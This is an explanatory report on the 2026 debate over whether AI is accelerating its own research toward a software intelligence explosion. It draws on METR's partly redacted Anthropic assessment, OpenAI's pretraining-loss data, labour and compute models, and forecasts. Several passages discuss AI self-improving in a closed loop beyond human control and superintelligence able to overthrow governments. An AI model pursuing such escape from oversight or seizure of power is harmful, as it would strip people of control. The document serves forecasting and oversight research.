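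Noah Smith expects extraordinarily powerful AI by 2040 with or without an intelligence explosion, and he thinks the argument over one may be a distraction. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he complains that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent a runaway. Anyone who shares his expectation needs a plan for powerful AI that doesn't depend on r being above 1.

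But broad automation would give the public more warning than a software explosion. Its effects would appear in employment figures, company accounts and elections for years before AI reached its full power. A software explosion could happen on chips a company already had, and outsiders might learn of it only when the company released a product or chose to tell them. Narayanan expects AI's economic effects to take decades, but he still thinks people could lose control of AI if it improved itself in a fully closed loop. He considers that loop a more important and practical target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses.

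## How each side reads the speed-up measured inside AI companies

In November 2026 outsiders got an unusually close look at how fast AI companies are improving their models. On 5 November METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and on 22 November OpenAI published figures showing an even sharper speed-up. Proponents of a software explosion think AI is already speeding up its own development. Some skeptics suspect the cause is a new training method that reached Anthropic late, while others accept that AI is helping but see no sign that the help compounds.

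### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR runs on donations and takes no payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). It also saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models, though Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that it neither asked for nor received access to the models.

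Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Cunningham and colleagues used to measure AI capability. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'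 models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later change look bigger.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

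So far AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on the dispute over scarce compute, but outsiders can't assess it because Anthropic redacted the details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes the estimates of algorithmic progress that outsiders would need to calculate r for Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions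 made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. According to Brinsa, the company's public report in August described AI's help as substantial but short of doubling research speed. Its private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated that one of its leading indicators implied 1.97. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

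Many observers had expected a smaller speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to encourage developers to adopt log-perplexity as a common measure of progress. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss that models minimise in pretraining. At each point in a text, researchers look up the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

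*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports how well models predicted text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37% (a score of about 0.99), and GPT-4 gave it 40% (about 0.91). A model that gave it 47% (about 0.76) began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

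*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The usual scaling formula predicts that loss will fall by less each year if compute grows steadily.

The effective compute needed for a given fall in loss depends on the lowest possible loss (the floor), so a sevenfold change in the slope does not mean that software improved seven times as fast. With a scaling slope of 0.09, about what Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 takes about seven times as much effective compute if the floor is zero, and about 160 times as much if the floor is 0.5. OpenAI's chart also plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like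 to see it plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs.

The earlier slope may also be a poor baseline. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from reasoning and other training after pretraining. If the company then put more effort into pretraining, loss could have started falling quickly without much help from AI. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could have hidden some of the earlier progress, and it admits that the held-out dataset is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

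Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent avalanche in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That would be a year after the break in the data. The figures are good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI has sped up, but they don't show who or what sped it up.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

The companies have also published figures on how much work their AI does. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day as before, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Tom's Hardware, and in May it succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months.

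In July METR's Thomas Kwa worked out what the eightfold figure might mean for research. His simplest model treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else:

U = M^β

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and the amount of code they produce increases eightfold, each person does about 2.8 times as much research.

This result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other research work. If the two are strong complements, researchers would use AI to spend less time coding. Each hour of coding would then have to produce 23 times as much code for total code output to rise eightfold, and the time saved would make researchers 2.75 times as productive overall. If code is a good substitute for other work, they would spend most of their time coding, but each hour would produce only about five times as much code, and they would be 2.9 times as productive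 overall.

The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code still represents as much useful work as it used to. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for that, and for the likelihood that AI helps most with unimportant code, lowers Kwa's estimate to around two. People may also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

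Making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up AI progress by less than that, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Under this formula, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research.

Staff estimates of the speed-up are even less reliable. In the METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. In a separate METR (2026) survey, people said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely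 that the gain was truly fourfold, meaning as useful as giving every employee four hours for each hour of the working day.

### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) uses the public conclusion of METR's assessment of Anthropic to infer how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

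Capabilities depend on both training compute and software, so if compute keeps growing at its old pace, software progress must more than double in speed for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that it must become two to three times as fast. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally to research, so labour would have to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

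Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the human workforce still grows at its old pace. AI therefore has to help more and more to keep progress at the new speed. Cotra guesses that after several months, AI must be making researchers about ten times as productive. She compares this to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated the gain from their best internal model at about 12 times, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

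Cotra's headline conclusion is that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Her result depends heavily on which of METR's estimates she uses and on how much compute matters. The table repeats her first two steps for different estimates, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. The figures assume that software used to supply half of progress and that AI's labour caused all of the acceleration.

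| Overall pace compared with before | Software pace | Labour needed if it counts for half of research | Labour needed if it counts for a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest estimate) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 2.8 times | 7.8 times | 22 times |
| 2.9 times (highest estimate) | 4.8 times | 23 times | 111 times |

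With the all-developer estimate and equal weights, AI would have made researchers about three times as productive, close to Kwa's figure for coding agents alone. A larger figure wouldn't necessarily strengthen the proponents' case. If researchers are ten times as productive but software is improving only two to three times as fast, most of the extra labour is being wasted because some other input is in short supply.

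The table alone doesn't show that a faster pace will lead to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, each new model has to keep multiplying research labour, and the extra labour has to keep producing progress even as ideas get harder to find. METR's estimate of the current pace doesn't establish either condition.

### A faster pace and a self-sustaining loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings moved him strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to accelerate afterwards. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he had realised, but he changed his mind only slightly about whether a shortage of compute would hold that labour back.

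He argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck. In the formula that he and Epoch AI argued over, a ρ of −1 with equal weights caps research at twice its starting pace, which is hard to reconcile with Cotra's estimate. Milder bottlenecks are easily consistent with it. With ten times the labour, a ρ of −0.4 and a ρ of 0 give fairly similar speed-ups, and METR's data are too rough to distinguish them. The speed-ups differ widely only with far more labour.

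OpenAI's own report on how AI is speeding up its research contains some evidence for the skeptics' view. Grendel1209 (2026), a LessWrong user, points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens as in July, and that code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of compute for experiments would explain this, but researchers could also have been running larger experiments or choosing them better.

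Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, if r is about 1, the loop sustains itself only if each additional point on the capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Data on Anthropic allow a rough test. Its staff reported a fourfold gain in March, and the Slack polls showed a twelvefold gain in October. METR's trend for Anthropic is about 29 points a year, or 17 points over those seven months. If productivity tripled over 17 points, it rose by 6.7% a point. Dividing that by 15% gives the loop a strength of a little over 0.4, which is well above Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 but too weak to sustain itself.

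If r is 2.1 instead, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop is almost self-sustaining. The calculation assumes the staff's answers are accurate and compares two surveys that weren't designed to be compared. If the staff overestimated the rise in their productivity, the loop is weaker. Even so, the calculation shows that a company could double its pace, and its staff could feel 12 times as productive, while the loop still depended on new chips and new people.

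#### Growth in compute

METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute kept growing. Kwa estimated in July that compute was tripling every year, which alone raises research input about 1.6-fold a year under Greenblatt's weights. A software-only explosion would lack both that contribution and the gains from larger training runs.

If software used to supply half of progress and now improves 2.8 times as fast, software alone would advance capabilities at 1.4 times the old overall pace, not 1.9 times. Progress would be slower still without new chips for experiments. METR's data therefore count against the skeptical claim that Anthropic simply started adding training compute faster, but not against the claim that progress would fade if companies stopped adding it. OpenAI's loss figures don't count against either claim.

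#### A single step up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of comments, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers the most specific alternative explanation, which is that Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were not yet good enough to be the cause. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice.

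Epoch AI had also concluded in April that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, mainly because of reasoning models. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist. It thinks other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025, but says AI is now the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Its reasons are among the redacted evidence. The persistence of the faster pace does not by itself show that AI is the main reason, because OpenAI's models also kept improving at their new rate after 2024.

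If nostalgebraist is right, proponents can still find some support in the data. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts AI's contribution has to believe that research itself became more productive, which would also strengthen a feedback loop. But reasoning training may have produced a one-time gain.

The acceleration might also have come largely from one unusually good model. Mowshowitz accepts that the data from public models alone could fit a jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. The newer internal models that METR included make a jump alone implausible. However, dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well.

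None of these fits shows compounding. METR's main estimate compares a steady rate before October 2025 with a faster steady rate afterwards, whereas a self-reinforcing loop would make the rate keep rising. A year of noisy scores is too short to distinguish a straight line from a gentle upward curve. Proponents can use Cotra's argument to reply that AI's help may have to grow just to keep the line straight. But a software explosion requires more than growing help that only holds the pace steady while companies also add chips and staff.

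#### Tasks with clear answers

METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure. Companies can train models for well-specified tasks like these more easily than for open-ended research, where models still show serious weaknesses in tests of research taste.

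Pretraining loss avoids some of this problem because it doesn't depend on a list of exam questions. But OpenAI measured it only on its own code, and a model that predicts code better may still be poor at deciding what to try next. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic researchers, who could describe where AI's judgement helps or fails in their daily work, but most of what METR learned about bottlenecks during its time at Anthropic is redacted.

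## What each side says would change its mind

Both sides have explained their views at length but have said much less about what would change their minds. Most of the available tests follow from their arguments, and nobody has promised to concede if a test result contradicts their view. Someone whose prediction fails can often drop one premise and keep the conclusion.

### Conditions that people have stated

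In their 2025 call for experiments, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill gave one of the few explicit conditions for a change of mind. They wrote that they might consider a software explosion less likely if most software progress turned out to come from better data. Jerry Han and Dwarkesh Patel then tested this on small models and attributed about two thirds of the gains to data, but Patel did not become more skeptical. He argued that machine learning researchers can improve data without being experts in anything else, in which case automated researchers could too.

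Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a 15% rise in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with a recent figure of about 9%. They consider tracking the loop's strength, and estimating when it might cross the threshold, arguably the most important measurement for the question. A reading of 15% would persuade only people who accept their assumption that r, the return to research, is about 1.

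Ege Erdil bases his 10–20% probability on the weakness of the current evidence, which leaves open what evidence would be strong enough. Daniel Kokotajlo admits he is somewhat uncertain whether progress would speed up greatly after full automation, the step Erdil most wants evidence for.

The evidence that has already changed people's minds may be a better guide. Patel cites figures from inside the companies as well as AI's results in mathematics. Over the summer of 2026, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from spending about $1,000 a day on internal coding agents to over $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show how much of the work AI does, so they are better evidence about automation than about r. Mowshowitz describes many forecasters revising their dates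 after METR's report on Anthropic, though many others remain skeptical. Tom Davidson treated automation and acceleration as separate questions and changed his mind much more about automation.

Ho, by contrast, came to see an explosion as less likely after concluding that much of the measured progress had depended on growing compute.

### Forecasts for 2027

Kokotajlo and Erdil ended their November conversation with predictions for the coming year. In Patel's summary, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo himself was more guarded, calling full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 and saying it might come in 2028 or 2029. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

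If Erdil's predictions come true, that won't count against Kokotajlo, since a superintelligence could presumably play video games too. If AI still can't beat some of those games at the end of 2027, both men will have been too optimistic, though Kokotajlo will have been off by much more.

Full automation would be a sharper test, but seeing it in 2027 should move a neutral observer much more than not seeing it. Suppose Kokotajlo gives it a 55% chance that year and a skeptic gives it 10%. Full automation would then be 5.5 times as likely on Kokotajlo's view, while its absence would be only twice as likely on the skeptic's (90% against 45%). Even if full automation happened, it would still be unclear whether progress would then accelerate.

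Paul Christiano's forecast, which Patel published in mid-November 2026, also has a date. It gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If it doesn't exist by November 2027, that would be weak evidence against him, since he thought this the more likely outcome. The forecast also assumes that nobody slows development down. If companies or governments did, as he and Kokotajlo both want, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been right.

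*AI 2027* made many smaller predictions, which its authors have started to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July 2026, new data had raised the figure to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's final stretch, from AI that does all the coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training compute and staff to grow more slowly, which would delay it further unless AI's own contribution made up the difference. The grades cover a year in which people still directed nearly all AI research, so they test the scenario's dates but provide little evidence about what happens once AI takes over that research.

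### If there is no superintelligence by 2036

Beren Millidge, John Schulman and Charlie O'Neill gave Patel reasons why superintelligence might not exist in 2036. These were not conditions for changing their minds, but each implies something observers could look for in the meantime.

In Millidge's scenario, AI never generalises far beyond its benchmarks. It keeps passing tests that were supposed to show it would transform everything, and then has less effect than expected. He compared this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easier for machines than tasks people find easy. The scenario also requires that nobody work out how to make AI learn continually on the job. Millidge considers it unlikely, but it would become more plausible if benchmark scores kept rising while performance on unfamiliar work did not improve.

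Schulman described a cycle in which a new model comes out, people are amazed and call it general intelligence, and after about a month of use it starts to seem dumb. Even a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times as productive, because the work is still limited by whatever the model does badly. He thinks more of these cycles may be coming than people expect. On this account, each new model would bring a burst of productivity that was soon limited by another weakness, and the bursts would not get larger.

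O'Neill doubted that hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI only slightly better than every human researcher would overcome all other bottlenecks, because they might keep refining the wrong design. A long run of ever smaller refinements, with no new method replacing the existing one, would support this doubt.

### Experiments that would narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill proposed three kinds of experiment. The first isolates the effect of data. Researchers train models using combinations of old and new recipes and datasets, as Han and Patel later did, and measure how much compute each combination needs to reach the same score. Because they control both the recipe and the dataset, they don't have to separate the two effects statistically using published results.

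Han and Patel's study, which cost somewhere between tens of thousands of dollars and about $100,000 in computing, did not separate new human writing from material that AI could filter or generate. A more useful version would hold the stock of human text fixed and let AI agents improve the dataset by any method. The result would favour proponents if the gains continued and skeptics if they soon ran out.

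The second proposal is to assign compute budgets to researchers at random and measure how much each researcher improves the software. If researchers with small budgets achieve nearly as much as those with large ones, a fixed stock of chips is a weak constraint. The table shows how much research would remain after a cut in compute, using the formula from the dispute over compute with equal weights for labour and compute.

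| ρ | Research left with a tenth of the compute | With a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 3.2% |
| −0.2 | 28% | 1.0% |
| −0.4 | 24% | 0.5% |
| −1 | 18% | 0.2% |

Cutting teams' compute tenfold would barely help distinguish the two positions. If luck and skill typically make the output of teams with equal budgets differ by a factor of 2.7, it would take about 240 teams in each group to tell a ρ of 0 from a ρ of −0.4. With a thousandfold cut, five or six teams in each group would be enough. Companies are unlikely to cut a human team's compute that much, but they could do so for teams of AI agents working on a small model.

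Cunningham and colleagues want companies to randomise labour as well as compute, which would show directly how well one replaces the other. They acknowledge this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of people. A still cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would help to settle how much labour and compute each matter today, but it would provide almost no information about ρ, which measures how easily one can substitute for the other. If the two have equal weights, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research 1.41 times when ρ is 0 and 1.38 times when it is −0.4. No manager can estimate the speedup precisely enough to distinguish between those values.

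Ho and Whitfill's third proposal is to test whether the methods that look best in small training runs are still best in large ones. A stable ranking would support the proponents' case, because automated researchers could rely on small experiments. Ho and Whitfill point out that a test at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a handful of companies could do it. Outside researchers have published smaller versions with mixed results.

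Whitfill and Wu's 2025 study of four AI companies gave contradictory answers about compute. They ended it by announcing randomised trials to estimate how easily labour and compute replace each other, but did not describe who would take part or what the trials would measure. They also planned to estimate how fast ideas get harder to find and how much researchers duplicate one another's work. In September 2026, their paper with Cunningham still listed data with randomised labour and compute among the kinds that researchers lack.

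That paper also calls for a trial to measure what better AI adds to research. A company could give some researchers its newest model and others an older one, then compare what they accomplish. If the models were five points apart on the capability index, the first group would have to do twice as much research as the second to meet the 15% threshold. At 9% a point, it would do about 1.5 times as much. METR's early trial of coding tools compared tasks on which developers could use AI with tasks on which they couldn't, so it doesn't show how the benefit grows as models improve.

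### What observers could learn without an experiment

The most direct natural test would be a company whose compute stopped growing. If its staff kept growing but AI did not help with the research, software progress would gradually slow from threefold a year to about 1.3-fold, based on Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI. With Ryan Greenblatt's weight of 0.4 on compute, it would slow to 1.7-fold. Both sides should therefore expect a slowdown while people do the research. They disagree about what happens after the research is fully automated, because proponents expect progress to then accelerate on the same chips.

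No leading company has stopped adding chips, and the total supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues think shortages of power or capital could eventually slow that growth. An industry-wide shortage would be a better test than a single company that could no longer afford chips, because that company might also lose its best staff.

Ho and Whitfill also suggest checking where past advances came from. If nearly all came from companies with a lot of compute, compute was probably essential. If the same few people kept producing them wherever they worked, research taste (skill at choosing what to try) probably mattered more. A small group's success would support the proponents' view only if its method also worked in large runs and the group had not simply trained its model to imitate a bigger one.

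The third thing to watch is whether each gain from AI's help leads to a larger one. If this feedback loop sustains itself, AI progress should keep speeding up even after accounting for new chips and staff.

| Observation | What proponents expect | What skeptics expect | How things stand in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all research tasks at a leading company | Within a few years, perhaps in 2027 | Much later; Erdil's median is 2040 | Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August |
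| Research productivity gained per point of AI capability | Passes about 15% and keeps rising | Levels off below it | About 9% and rising, based partly on staff estimates |
| Pace of progress after AI's first large contribution | Further and larger increases | One increase, then a steady or slowing pace | Faster at Anthropic and OpenAI, with no clear sign of compounding |
| Progress with fixed compute after full automation | Accelerates for several orders of magnitude | Slows before or soon after a tenfold gain | Nobody can observe it yet |
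| Advances by groups with little compute | Common, and useful at large scale | Rare, or useful only in small models | Efficiency has risen more slowly in small runs than at the frontier |
| Large cuts in compute for randomly chosen teams | Research falls much less than compute | Research falls almost in proportion | No published trial |
| Methods chosen in small runs | Usually remain the best in large runs | Often lose their advantage | Mixed results, none near frontier scale |
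| AI on open-ended research | Catches up soon after coding | Stays well behind | One AI-written paper passed peer review at a workshop, but human graders rejected both papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues |

### Results that both sides could claim

*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why new evidence may not settle the argument. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that levelled off. Each group's assumptions let it explain away evidence against its view.

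A skeptic could cite models' struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited general intelligence. A proponent could answer that the models had poor software for controlling a computer and would catch up quickly once somebody improved it. When AI takes over more research tasks, the proponent sees a growing supply of AI labor that will help automate the rest. The skeptic replies that AI has taken the tasks that were easiest to define and check, and is only approaching the next obstacle sooner.

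CSET describes four paths that could look alike in the early years, because the share of automated work rises in all of them. In the first, AI takes over more of the work and progress explodes. In the second, AI takes over just as much, but each advance contributes too little to the next, and progress fizzles out. In the third, a few tasks can't readily be automated and hold back the rest. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", people keep finding new contributions that AI can't yet make, so research might move very quickly and still depend on people.

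A brief acceleration could also be mistaken for the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making calculations run faster on a chip. Some of these improvements are limited, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double in speed. Suppose a system spends equal amounts of compute on two processes and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient, but a further tenfold improvement adds only about 9%.

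Full automation would also be ambiguous, because the number of human researchers is a poor measure of what AI can do. A company might keep people in research because of regulation or habit when AI could already replace them, or it might dismiss them before AI could do the whole job and then find that progress slowed.

### Why the answer may come late

AI companies hold most of the evidence that could show which side is right. They use new models in their own research before releasing them, and only they know how many ideas failed at large scale or how many experiments were waiting for chips. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for this evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their work, or whether automation speeds up progress on capabilities more than progress on safety.

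Existing reporting requirements either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which measurements to report, according to the September paper by Chan and colleagues. The information companies volunteer is incomplete and uneven. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider standard reports on research bottlenecks, the share of contributions AI makes, and the growth of software efficiency. In Forethought's November podcast, Davidson and James Tillman also argued for publishing such data.

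Some of the data would reveal little about a company's methods. Cunningham and colleagues show that the growth of research input can be calculated from the growth of total research spending, corrected for changes in chip prices, salaries and other input costs. If a company triples its spending in a year while those costs fall by a quarter, its research input grows fourfold. If its software also becomes three times as efficient, r is about 0.8. Without the correction, r would appear to be 1. Companies would also have to say how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Nobody outside the companies has good figures for how much they spend on running AI researchers.

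Better data could settle some questions before AI research is fully automated. Trials with AI agents could show how badly research suffers when compute is scarce, and company records could show how often small experiments give misleading results. Neither would show the complete loop, in which AI systems build the next generation of AI researchers. An experiment in which frontier agents improve a tiny model can measure what their research yields but not the feedback, because the tiny model doesn't become the next researcher.

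CSET arranges research tasks on a ladder, from engineering to running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. Full automation requires AI to reach the top rung, and evidence about that rung may appear only shortly before AI reaches it. CSET suggests measuring how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next, though it doubts that anyone could reliably detect an explosion in advance or rule one out. It knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, but researchers have since begun to test AI's experimental designs and whole research projects.

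Detecting a software intelligence explosion after it had started would also take time. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the first two doublings of software efficiency after full automation would take 7.9 months, compared with 9 months at a steady pace. Noisy measurements could easily hide that difference. The gap would be clearer after four doublings, which would take 12.5 months instead of 18. By then the software would be 16 times as efficient, and the next four doublings would take about four months.
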